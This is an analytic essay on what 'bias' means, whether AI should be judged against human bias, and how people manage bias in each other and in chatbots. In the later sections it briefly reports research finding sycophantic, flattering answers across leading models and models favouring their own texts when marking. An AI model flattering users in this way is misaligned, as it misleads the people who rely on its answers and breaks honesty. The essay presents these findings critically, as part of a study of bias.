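# Human bias as a standard for judging AI bias, and whether unbiased AI is a coherent goal

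## What it means to call a person or a model biased

Bias is a systematic departure from a norm, the standard by which a judgment counts as correct or fair. Judges, doctors, recruiters and journalists all show it, and societies have developed ways of dealing with it, such as appeal courts and anti-discrimination law. AI systems now do some of the same work. Many of them are language models, which a developer trains to continue text, using large amounts of it, and then trains further to answer and act as the developer wants. Researchers have found bias in AI systems too, and their findings bear on two disputes. The first is whether a model does well enough if it is less biased than the people who would otherwise decide, or whether it should meet a fixed standard however badly people do. The second is whether unbiased AI could exist at all, given that people disagree about what an unbiased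 answer to a contested question would be. Both disputes depend on what "bias" means, and people use the word in several ways.

The word "bias" entered English in the 1500s, and its modern senses come from lawn bowling, according to Thomas Kelly, a Princeton philosopher whose book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) is central to the recent philosophical debate. Makers of the balls weighted one side, usually with lead, so that a ball rolled in a curve. Most current uses keep the idea of a pull in one direction, away from the path a thing would otherwise take.

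### Bias and noise

Take a person who weighs 70 kilograms and owns two bathroom scales. One shows 72 every morning. The other is erratic and shows 68 or 72 with equal chance. Statisticians call the gap between an instrument's average reading and the true value its bias. Scatter around that average, leaning in no particular direction, is noise, and its usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The two add up to the average squared error:

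mean squared error = bias² + variance

That gives 2² + 0 = 4 for the steady scale and 0 + 2² = 4 for the erratic one. They are equally bad by this measure, but they need different repairs. Averaging a month of readings from the erratic scale will usually bring the owner within half a kilogram of the truth, but averaging won't correct the steady one. Subtracting two kilograms from every reading fixes the steady scale but makes the erratic one worse, because it would then show 66 or 70 and its average squared error would double to 8. The owner cannot tell from a single reading of 72 which scale she is standing on. Similarly, one harsh sentence from a judge or one odd answer from a model is weak evidence of bias, and showing bias takes a pattern over many comparable cases.

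Tara Emory and Maura Grossman, in Judicature's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026), note that errors in large bodies of data tend to run in different directions and cancel out. But if the data come from sensors that all err in the same direction, any model trained on them learns the error.

### Four senses of the word

People use "bias" in many senses, even within psychology, as Hahn and Harris (2014) observed in a survey of the field. Four senses come up often in arguments about AI.

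In the statistical sense, bias is systematic error. A tool that predicts the outcome of lawsuits from the records of a few jurisdictions will make systematic errors when lawyers use it elsewhere, and calling it biased doesn't blame anyone. In the cognitive sense, bias is a systematic departure from good reasoning. After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, many people expect tails, although the odds are still even. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it violates probability theory. The psychologist Stafford points out in *good bias* that identifying any such bias assumes a standard that human judgment fails to meet.

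*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) illustrates the moral sense of "biased" with an invented case. Mary applies to a graduate programme in mathematics, and an evaluator who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought turns her down. To call him biased in this sense is to accuse him of treating her unfairly.

The legal sense is narrower and depends on the jurisdiction. American courts recognise two main forms. Disparate treatment is a decision that intentionally disadvantages a legally protected group. Disparate impact is a practice that looks neutral but has discriminatory effects. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes a case that resembles disparate impact, though Stinson's argument is ethical and reports no court ruling. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers.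 Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the end of the alphabet can stand in for race. In the 2000 American census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

### How bias enters a language model

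The developer's software first adjusts a model's millions or billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next word well in a vast collection of documents. People then write sample answers or mark the better of two answers, and further training pushes the model towards what they preferred. The developer chooses which documents to include, what instructions to give the raters and which behaviour to reward. Users then apply the model, sometimes to tasks nobody had in mind when building it.

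Bias can enter at each of these points. It can come from the text. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review by Waters and Honenberger (2025), gives the examples of a model that leans towards individualist and Western views because most of its sources are in English, and of one that links "doctor" more strongly with "male" than with "female". Human labels reflect the labeller's mood, culture and incentives. Emory and Grossman report that junior lawyers who review batches in which almost every document is irrelevant consistently mark a few as relevant, because finding none feels like failing at the job. A developer's choice of goal can be biased before there are any data, as in Stinson's example of a project to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Bias can also affect how people use a model. Waters and Honenberger describe nurses who come to favour a diagnostic machine over physicians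 even where its error rate is significant.

People disagree about how much of this bias comes from the data. In June 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied to critics that such systems are biased when their data are biased. That was a reasonable explanation for the sharpening tool, but it does not generalise. In the Toronto case, the list of surnames was accurate, so there were no errors in the data to fix. The bias came from using an otherwise harmless rule to ration something scarce.

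### Kelly's account

Weighted balls, opinion polls, judges and newspapers can all be biased. Kelly defines bias in all these cases as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Random error, or noise, doesn't count because it isn't systematic. The norm must be genuine, meaning that it binds the person or thing being judged, and which norms bind a person can depend on their role. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse retells his example of Frieda, who is sure before the trial that the defendant is guilty. Her certainty makes her biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime.

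Kelly separates two senses of "biased". In the pejorative sense, to call someone biased is to criticise them for departing from a genuine norm. In the non-pejorative sense, to call something biased is to say, without criticism, that it departs from a standard of correctness, such as the even odds of a fair coin. Other philosophers treat the non-pejorative sense as the basic one. Antony (2022) remarks that anyone can bias a coin by bending it, and that nothing is wrong with the coin. Johnson goes further and defines a bias as something that steers a mind or a machine to one conclusion where the evidence allows several, as when human vision assumes that light comes from above. Inductive bias, the computer science term for the assumptions that let a learner go beyond the examples it has seen, fits this definition. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many paradigm cases of bias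 are not best understood as filling a gap in the evidence. Mary's evaluator, for example, may have had her excellent grades in front of him and ignored them.

Kelly connects the two senses through symmetry. Most clear cases of bias involve treating like cases differently. If one of two equally qualified applicants gets in because of sex or race, swapping those traits would swap the result, and a symmetry that ought to hold is broken. Testers can run this check on a model by changing only the name on a CV. The cases must be alike in relevant ways. A judge who convicts on strong evidence and acquits on weak evidence treats people differently but is not biased. Kelly also doesn't think that like cases must always be treated alike. He cites Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that starves between two identical bales of hay unless it favours one.

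### Cases that strain the account

Some regular mistakes do not sound like bias. Kelly gives the examples of a person who always mispronounces certain words or always makes mistakes in long division. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives another example, from basketball. When an attacking player runs into a defender, the foul is on the attacker if the defender was in place, and on the defender if he slid sideways into the attacker's path. A referee who blames the attacker every time, equally often for both teams, departs from the rules systematically, so he is biased on Kelly's definition. The reviewer's intuition, however, is that he is merely incompetent.

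Whether a referee's calls are biased depends on which cases he should have treated alike. Suppose a basketball referee favours defenders over attackers, whichever team they play for. He is not biased between the teams, but he may be biased in another way, because a team that relies on driving at the basket would have a fair complaint.

The example of the coach is harder for Kelly to explain. Forrest Gregg, who played American football for Vince Lombardi, said that Lombardi treated all his players the same, like dogs. If people are owed respect, Lombardi consistently broke that norm, so Kelly's definition counts him as biased. People would not ordinarily call him that, and Kelly himself writes elsewhere in the book of the "unbiased jerk", a phrase the reviewer finds puzzling given Kelly's definition. Judging by symmetry gives the more natural answer, that Lombardi was cruel but not biased,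 since any two players could change places and be treated the same.

Evidence that misleads people in a regular way can also leave them biased, according to Kelly, because he counts truth, or accuracy, among the norms of belief. For centuries, for example, people concluded from what they could see that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer objects that truth is the aim of belief, while the norm that binds a believer is to follow the evidence, which these people did. In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, the abstract of a talk, Kelly holds that a person can count as biased because of their social environment even if all their thinking works impeccably, and that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased.

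Training a model on old records raises this disagreement in practice. Waters and Honenberger mention a loan-approval system trained on American repayment data from 1931 to 2023, with no adjustment for the discrimination that shaped who could borrow and on what terms. If the system fits these records accurately, it is unbiased relative to the evidence it was given, but it may still be heavily biased in predicting how today's applicants would repay.

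Kelly's general defence against counterexamples is that he offers an explication, not a strict definition. An explication, a term he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is a refined version of a messy concept that captures what is theoretically important and may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer replies that the difference here is not marginal. Someone who keeps reasoning "if A then B; B; therefore A" systematically breaks a rule of logic, but hardly anyone would call that bias. Kelly also cannot easily treat logic as a neutral standard like the fair coin's, because people do criticise invalid arguments. The reviewer has the stronger argument about ordinary English. But an explication has to be useful, and this one is useful for AI mainly because anyone applying it must specify which norm a system has departed from.

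In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly relies on that sense to defend his account against would-be counterexamples, and again in his reply to scepticism about the external world, where he concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses. Berker argues that distinguishing pejorative from non-pejorative bias does not give Kelly what he needs in either case. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias*, offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are and denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. The dispute matters for AI because people often argue that bias in AI cannot be all bad, since every learning system needs some bias. If Berker is right, the premise and conclusion of that argument are about different things. Even if Kelly is right, people who make the argument still have to show that the bias a system needs is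 the kind its critics object to.

### Bias as asymmetry in AI

Waters and Honenberger define bias entirely in terms of Kelly's symmetry idea, as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", and consider it neither good nor bad in itself. A model with no asymmetries would misdescribe a world that has them and could not rank a better answer above a worse one. They propose that an asymmetry is almost always unacceptable for at least one of three reasons when it is unacceptable at all: it makes the system inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or departs from a sound procedure, such as the rules of probability.

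Waters and Honenberger see nothing to correct in a model that predicts prostate cancer and gives more false alarms for men than for women. They call it unacceptable, however, when a model that predicts reoffending gives more false alarms for African Americans than for white Americans. The arithmetic has the same form in both cases, so the distinction depends on a judgment about fairness, which can't be derived from the idea of asymmetry. They also sometimes stretch their definition. To make it cover plain error, for example, they describe a wrong answer as an asymmetry between the answer and reality, which makes "symmetry" hard to tell apart from "accuracy". These problems don't undermine their practical advice that anyone who calls a system biased should state which standard it violates, and whether and why the violation is undesirable in that setting.

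The advice matters because something can be biased by one standard and not by another. Emory and Grossman compare a gambler who secretly uses a die weighted to land on six with pupils who openly build an identical die for a class challenge that rewards sixes. Only the gambler cheats anyone. In the same Judicature article, they also claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand “bias” as a thick concept in recruitment discrimination*, discusses a claim by Cesario, a critic of bias experiments, that acting on a stereotype might not be an error by the rules of probability. That could happen where groups really do differ in their base rates, meaning how common an outcome is within each group. Seppälä replies that researchers may still have ethical reason to call the decision biased and erroneous, since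 it reflects illegal and morally condemnable discrimination.

Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and a model asked for a hundred short stories about a nurse makes the nurse a woman in ninety of them. The model is unbiased if the norm is to match the workforce, but heavily biased toward women if the norm is to show men and women equally often in every job. If the developer retrains it to write fifty stories of each kind, it becomes biased by the first norm and unbiased by the second. A critic who said only that the model "is biased" would be equally justified before and after the retraining.

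## The argument for judging AI against human bias

Once a critic has named the norm that a model departs from, someone still has to decide how large a departure is tolerable. A common answer is to look at people. If novelists also make nearly every nurse a woman, a developer might say, it is unreasonable to demand better of a model. The reasoning behind this reply has four premises and a conclusion:

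1. People make decisions with some bias.
2. Societies tolerate that bias where they can manage it.
3. The right way to judge an option is against what people would use instead.
4. The model's bias is no worse than people's, and no harder to manage.
5. So the model's bias is tolerable.

Hardly anyone disputes that people are biased, but the claim that societies tolerate this bias is less secure support for the argument. It describes what societies do, while the conclusion is about what they ought to accept. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that American law forbids discrimination, but it is often very hard to find out whether a person has discriminated. People lie about their reasons, and sometimes they don't know them. Some human bias therefore survives because nobody could prove it, without any society having decided to accept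 it. A developer can't use the survival of that bias to argue that society should tolerate bias in a model.

Premise 4 is a factual claim that may be true of a model on one task and false of the same model on another. Premise 3 is the argument's central philosophical claim. It expresses a comparative standard, which requires a decision-maker to be less biased than the available alternatives, whereas an absolute standard requires it to meet a fixed norm regardless of the alternatives.

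### What the comparison supports

On its own, the comparative standard supports only the conclusion that the less biased of two otherwise equal options is preferable. If the model is merely "no worse" than people, the two may be tied, and the standard gives no reason to prefer the model. People who use the argument usually want to conclude more than this, either that an employer may use the model or that its developer need not improve it further.

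Suppose one landlord turns away two in ten black applicants because of their race, and another turns away one in ten. A black family would do better to apply to the second, but neither landlord is entitled to discriminate. An option can therefore be preferable without being permissible. Even a permissible option can need correction. For example, a car with a faulty part may be legal to drive even though the manufacturer owes its owner a repair.

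A model's defenders need more than a comparison with people to show that the model is permissible. They also need a premise about the minimum that applicants, patients or defendants are owed. If they claim that the model is acceptable without further correction, they also need evidence that the remaining bias is impossible or impractical to remove.

### An invented example

An employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, whose members are equally well qualified. The norm is that both groups should have equal pass rates. The firm's human screeners pass 300 applicants from group A and 270 from group B, so they favour group A by 3 percentage points. A model passes 300 and 280, a gap of 2 points. The firm could also have people review the applications with names and other identifying details removed, in which case they would pass 300 and 290, a gap of 1 point.

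The model is less biased than current practice, since ten more people from group B get through. It still fails an absolute standard of zero bias, as do both human procedures, and it is more biased than anonymised review. An employer who compares the model only with its present screeners will correctly call it an improvement, but that comparison omits the least biased option. The employer may have good reasons to reject anonymised review, such as cost or delay, but would then have to defend the model on those grounds rather than as the least biased choice.

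The developer might also remove identifying details from the applications before the model reads them. If that cut the model's gap to half a point, the corrected model would be one of the available alternatives, and the uncorrected one would be worse by comparison. So when people apply the comparative standard to every realistic option, a model often needs further correction to meet it. A model's remaining bias is acceptable under this standard only when no better option is available.

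An absolute standard of zero bias would exclude every model and every human screener. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the American standards agency NIST, states that zero risk of bias is not possible in an AI system. An absolute standard can also be set above zero. A limit of 2.5 points would admit the model but exclude the present screeners, and a limit of 1.5 would exclude both. Someone has to justify the number, a difficulty the comparative standard seems to avoid.

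Yu and Xi (2021), in *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions With Machine Learning*, give the comparative idea a mathematical form. Take two sets of decisions, Y₀ and Y₁, about the same applicants, and subtract one from the other for each applicant. The two sets are relatively fair to each other if the average difference is the same in both groups:

mean of (Y₀ − Y₁) in group A = mean of (Y₀ − Y₁) in group B

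Suppose the model's decisions are scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. Compared with the present screeners' decisions, they differ by an average of 0 in group A and +0.01 in group B, so the model leans towards group B by one percentage point. Compared with decisions from anonymised review, they differ by 0 in group A and −0.01 in group B, so the model leans towards group A. Yu and Xi also apply statistical tests to rule out chance. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to agree on what perfectly fair decisions would look like. But it measures bias only relative to the reference set, so whoever chooses that set can change the direction of the result.

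One of Yu and Xi's examples is an earlier study of American professional basketball, which found that white NBA referees tended to call more fouls on black players than black referees did. This is evidence that the two groups of referees differed, but it doesn't establish which group followed the rules more closely, or whether either did.

### Who holds the comparative view

Kleinberg and colleagues, who include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, hold a careful version of the view. Their argument covers screening decisions, such as whom to hire or which defendants to jail before trial, and algorithms that predict how each person will turn out. They write that an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". They cite a study of pre-trial release in New York, which estimated that better predictions could in principle allow the city to jail 42% fewer people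 with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to African Americans and Hispanics, who made up nine in ten people in jail.

Their support depends on developers storing the training data and every other component of the algorithm so that outsiders can examine them, and on the law regulating the people who choose the algorithm's goal and data. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also call it naive, and even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". They argue that a well-regulated algorithm can be preferable to unaided human judgment, which gives developers no reason to stop correcting their algorithms.

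The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is friendlier to industry. In ITIF's *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, David Moschella retells the joke about two campers who meet a bear. One puts on her running shoes, explaining that she doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other camper. Moschella says that digital services likewise only need to be better than the available alternatives, and that they usually can be.

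The joke suits a choice between two products better than it suits the people being judged. An applicant whom a model rejects unfairly gains nothing from knowing that human screeners would have rejected more people like her. Moschella also changes what AI is compared with. He starts with "the available alternatives", which would include anonymised review, but later aims for systems that outrun "the average human", which is often much easier.

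### Which people form the baseline

The average person is a poor baseline for judging AI on tasks that trained experts normally do. Hospitals have specialists read scans, so a model that reads them better than an untrained person isn't necessarily better than what patients already get. Experts are a better baseline for such tasks, although training doesn't guarantee fairness. Moschella lists ten failings of experts, including relying on stereotypes, overvaluing their own experience and resisting admitting mistakes.

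Experts also tend to work inside institutions that constrain and review their decisions. A judge must follow rules of evidence and give reasons, and a higher court may overturn the result. Suppose the employer in the invented example lets rejected applicants ask for a second look, and this reduces the human gap from 3 points to 1.5. The model's gap of 2 is still smaller than the screeners' own gap, but larger than the gap left by the firm's whole procedure. If the employer would keep the second look after bringing in the model, the fair comparison is between the two complete procedures. ITIF accepts something like this for recourse, the means of challenging a decision. Moschella writes that in sensitive areas such as loans, operators of AI should at least match the recourse people had before AI.

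Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that institutions check human bias as much as people suppose. They cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. Appeals often need the court's permission, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Committees may also accept a justification without examining its quality. In a well-known 1970s experiment, people who asked to jump the queue for a photocopier succeeded more often if they added the empty justification "because I have to make copies".

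These are reasons to measure what an institution actually does for the people it serves, not to leave it out of the baseline. The baseline also varies between uses of a model. Some tenants who ask a chatbot about their rights would otherwise have asked a friend, and others would have seen a free legal adviser. The same answers might be an improvement for the first group but worse than the advice the second would have received.

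### Whether one standard should apply to both

Moschella complains of a "hi-tech double-standard" in which a single AI failure gets far more media coverage than everyday human misbehaviour. Philosophers have debated the charge in more depth, focusing mainly on transparency, or how well outsiders can learn the reasons for a decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that regulators demand more transparency from machines than anyone demands from people. In 2018, for example, a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks.

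Zerilli and colleagues argue that judges do not meet that standard, because the reasons judges give don't describe what happened in their brains and may be rationalisations. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If a friend stays in on a Saturday night, it is enough to learn that she is saving for a house, without knowing what her neurons did. A car insurer could explain its model's decision in a comparable way by telling a driver that she would have paid the lowest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of this kind should satisfy us in both cases, and that the strictness of the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

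They concede, however, that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They ask why, apart from efficiency, anyone would adopt a tool that was no more accurate or fair than a person. That question also counts against premise 4, which requires only that the model be no worse than a person.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A sensor sent a false reading of the plane's angle, and the software that relied on it pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design depended heavily on one sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to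 correct it, is of little use to her.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some neural networks cannot be explained in terms of beliefs. A network that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that matches no human concept. Outsiders can then explain its outputs only by examining its design.

The plane crash shows that investigators sometimes need to understand a system's design, but not that everyone who is refused a loan does. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument from control applies more widely. People can redesign an algorithm but cannot easily change how a brain works, so they are more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide. Algorithms should therefore face a higher standard by default. This default can be overridden, for instance if it would rule out a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

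Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, also wants stricter requirements for AI but denies that they amount to a double standard. He grants that people may be as opaque as machines, but thinks the stability, uniformity and safety of the hidden processes matter more, and that human ones are better in all three respects. He argues that human prejudice is predictable, while an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. He applies the same reasoning to the fear that AI could destroy humanity, which no human judge's hidden motives would lead to. His argument is plausible for discrimination, but he offers no measure of how often AI invents new forms of it. People can also discriminate in unfamiliar ways without AI, as Toronto's school boards did when they assigned places by surname.

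Some of this disagreement disappears if "standard" means a general rule instead of a fixed score. One such rule is that whoever is responsible for a decision should remove any bias they can remove with reasonable effort. It applies equally to an employer's staff and to its software. If the software is easier to correct, the rule requires the employer to correct it more, just as a rule to drive at a safe speed requires more caution from the driver of a loaded lorry than from the driver of a small car. It would be appropriate to tolerate equal gaps from people and models only if both were equally easy to correct.

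### Whether the reasons for tolerating people carry over

There are several reasons for putting up with some bias in people, and each gives a different answer when the decision-maker is a product.

Employers can train, supervise and replace their staff, but no one can directly remove a recruiter's prejudice. A developer can change a model's data, goal or instructions and train it again. This may not remove all the bias, so the developer can still be excused for bias it has tried and failed to remove, but not for bias that nobody has tried to remove.

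Zerilli and colleagues make a related distinction between intrinsic bias, which is part of a decision-maker's structure, and bias that comes from faulty inputs and goes away when someone corrects them. They argue that intrinsic bias is a bigger problem for people, and that AI mostly suffers from bad data. That fits a model that looks up an incorrect address. It fits a trained neural network less well because, as they explain in the same paper, training adjusts the network's internal connections. Correcting the training data afterwards doesn't change those connections until someone retrains the network.

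People also answer for what they do. A manager who discriminates may lose her job or have to defend her decision in court, whereas a model cannot be ashamed or pay damages. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because human motives can lead people astray, and that a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This reply addresses deterrence, but a woman who loses a job unfairly may also want compensation and an explanation from someone with the authority to put things right. The company that built or used the model can provide both, but she can count on getting them only where law or contract makes some company answerable.

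The last reason is that people have rights. An employer isn't allowed to read a recruiter's private messages to look for prejudice, and could hardly make her assess 10,000 fictitious applications to see how she treats each group. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote that people's right to privacy might justify a double standard of transparency, though they don't develop the idea. It seems to be one of the better arguments for treating people and models differently. A model has no private life. Its owner may have trade secrets, but a confidential inspection can protect those.

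So a gap of the same size does not by itself justify extending the tolerance in premise 2 to a model. People tolerate human bias partly because there are limits to what anyone can do about human minds, and partly because of what people owe one another.

### How people react to biased algorithms

The charge of a double standard assumes that the public judges machines more harshly than it judges people. Research on transparency provides some support for this. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

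Experiments on discrimination have found the opposite. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, most of them about an invented technology company that hires almost no women. Participants read that this was because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist consistently gave women lower ratings in the first stage of selection. The rest of the story was the same for everyone.

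In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination on scales from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did. Participants also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 versus 75), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 did not produce a significant result, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people before doing so. Five further studies found the same pattern, including two on race, one on age and one with about 1,500 people in Britain.

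Ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain the result. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and at the algorithm. Outrage did depend on who made the algorithm, even though the women in the story lost the same jobs in every version. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm whose makers the story didn't describe. It rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when it came from a company run by women with equal pay.

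Reactions to the employer were less consistent. Before hearing of any discrimination, participants were angrier with a company that used an algorithm for screening (24 out of 100) than with one that used a person (11). After they heard about it, the figures were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference, although the increase was smaller for the company that used an algorithm.

In another study, 225 men from the United States and Canada judged whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their average rating was 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a person had. The participants had just read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, so they may have given the lower rating because they reasonably doubted that an algorithm has intentions, rather than out of leniency. The result doesn't show how they would have judged a claim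 of disparate impact, for which discriminatory effects can be enough.

Bigman and colleagues do not call the lower outrage irrational. If outrage is a response to malice, it makes sense to feel less of it towards software. But outrage is then a poor guide to how much bias a model should be allowed, because a rejected applicant loses just as much when the bias is unintended. Other research doesn't show a settled public view of algorithms' fairness either. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which people saw algorithms as fairer than human decision-makers, less fair, or about the same.

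*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment, which surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that got it from outside.

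## How people handle bias in each other and in a model

Anyone who defends a model by pointing to human bias also has to show that the model's bias is no harder to manage. People routinely manage bias in each other, for instance by discounting a salesman's praise of his own goods or getting a second opinion before surgery. These practices depend on conditions that are often missing when someone is alone with a chatbot.

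### Discounting and disclosure

A homeowner asks a roofer whether her roof needs replacing. He earns more from a new roof than from a repair, so she gives his advice less weight if he recommends a new one, and more if he says a cheap repair will do. She can do this without knowing anything about roofs, as long as she knows which recommendation would earn him more. If her neighbours tell her how often he has recommended unnecessary work, she can also judge how much to discount his advice.

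A chatbot user rarely knows either thing. She can't tell from the developer's commercial interests which way an answer about rent control or back pain will lean. But developers do want people to keep using their products, and answers that agree with the user may help. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in Science by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers were common across leading models and could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. Flattery also increased people's trust in the model and their dependence on it, whereas a careful user would discount a flattering answer.

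Users also see too few of a model's answers to establish its track record, and the developer may replace the model before anyone has asked it enough comparable questions.

Disclosure helps when the listener couldn't have guessed the speaker's interest, as when a doctor tells a patient that she owns shares in the clinic she is recommending. The speaker must know about the bias and report it honestly. Asking a chatbot whether it is biased is a poor substitute. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that training a model to match people's preferences teaches it to state the unbiased answer, while the biased association continues to shape its decisions. They propose a public register of biases, for which independent auditors would run the same tests on every version of every model. Users could then look up the direction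 and rough size of a model's bias.

### Recusal, appeal and adversarial argument

A judge whose brother is suing someone steps aside, and a colleague hears the case. This works if somebody recognises the conflict and the colleague doesn't share it. Language models have a similar conflict when they mark written work. According to research that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite, models rate their own texts above those of other models even when human raters find them equally good. A school could give the marking to another company's model instead. But models also favour text written by language models over text written by people, so the replacement might have much the same bias if some pupils had used a chatbot and others hadn't.

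To appeal a decision, a person needs reasons they can contest and someone with the authority to reverse it. A bank can provide both to a customer its software has turned down. A person who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot can usually object only to the same chatbot. The chatbot may well change its answer, but many of the persuasion tactics that work on people also work on models, so the new answer may reflect the user's insistence rather than a real review.

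Opposing lawyers in court are openly partial, but the judge can still learn a lot from them because each has a reason to find what the other left out. A chatbot user can ask for the best case on each side, which is worth doing, especially if she would otherwise read only one. But the same model writes both cases. If it argues one side weakly, no opponent will point out the missing argument, and a user new to the subject is unlikely to notice.

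### Anonymous review and panels

Of these practices, anonymous review probably transfers best to a model. A user can apply it to a chatbot on her own, by deleting the names from a set of CVs or by describing a quarrel without saying which person she is. *Blinding to circumvent human biases* (Hertwig et al., 2023) discusses hiding information from algorithms as well as from people and institutions.

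Employers who try to reduce bias by hiding information about applicants have difficulty knowing what to hide. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, note that people tend not to recognise the full range of information that can bias them. For example, an employer may remove an applicant's name but leave in his membership of a Haitian American heritage club. Formal blinding policies also remain rare.

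Hiding information can also preserve a bias that is already in the evidence. If interviewers mark women down, a manager who sees only the scores will pass the bias on. To correct it, she has to know which applicants are women. University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes three experiments, with 3,621 participants, in which professional hiring managers faced this choice. The researchers told them that gender or race had unfairly influenced the scores and explained how to use that information to correct them. More than half chose not to see the applicants' gender or race, although they knew that their decision would be less fair and less accurate. When the bias came from the time of day of the interview, most chose to see the time. An employer who hides race and sex from a model but gives it biased interview scores has the same problem.

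A panel whose members lean in different directions can balance out some of their biases. Asking one chatbot the same question three times doesn't do this, because repetition reduces only noise. Asking three chatbots from different companies is better, but their agreement is weak evidence if the developers trained them on much the same text, since shared errors don't cancel. To get an independent second opinion, the user may need to consult a person or a document whose conclusions were reached in another way.

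### The bias blind spot

All these practices have limits among people too, partly because people are bad at recognising their own bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students. One was the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

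Stanford students might really be less prone to such biases than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, to 5.05 for the students themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, but remained statistically significant. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport produced a similar result.

The students rated themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take, all of which people eventually notice in themselves. Pronin and colleagues conclude that vanity can't be the whole explanation, and that people overlook the biases they cannot see operating. Warnings didn't help much. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted they had been accurate, even after reading how this bias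 could have affected them.

Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot partly to introspection. People look for bias in their conscious thoughts, but it often operates outside them. This is a serious problem for practices that rely on people to report their own bias, such as voluntary disclosure or letting judges decide whether to step aside. Appeals and opposing lawyers are less vulnerable because they don't require the biased person to admit bias.

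### Who counts as biased

The other source of the blind spot, according to Pronin, is people's conviction that they see the world as it is, which leads them to infer that anyone who sees it differently is biased. Kelly's account of bias helps explain why this inference is tempting. On his account, a biased person systematically departs from the correct answer, so whom people call biased depends partly on what they think the correct answer is. Two people who disagree about abortion may read the same chatbot answer and each find it slanted towards the other side.

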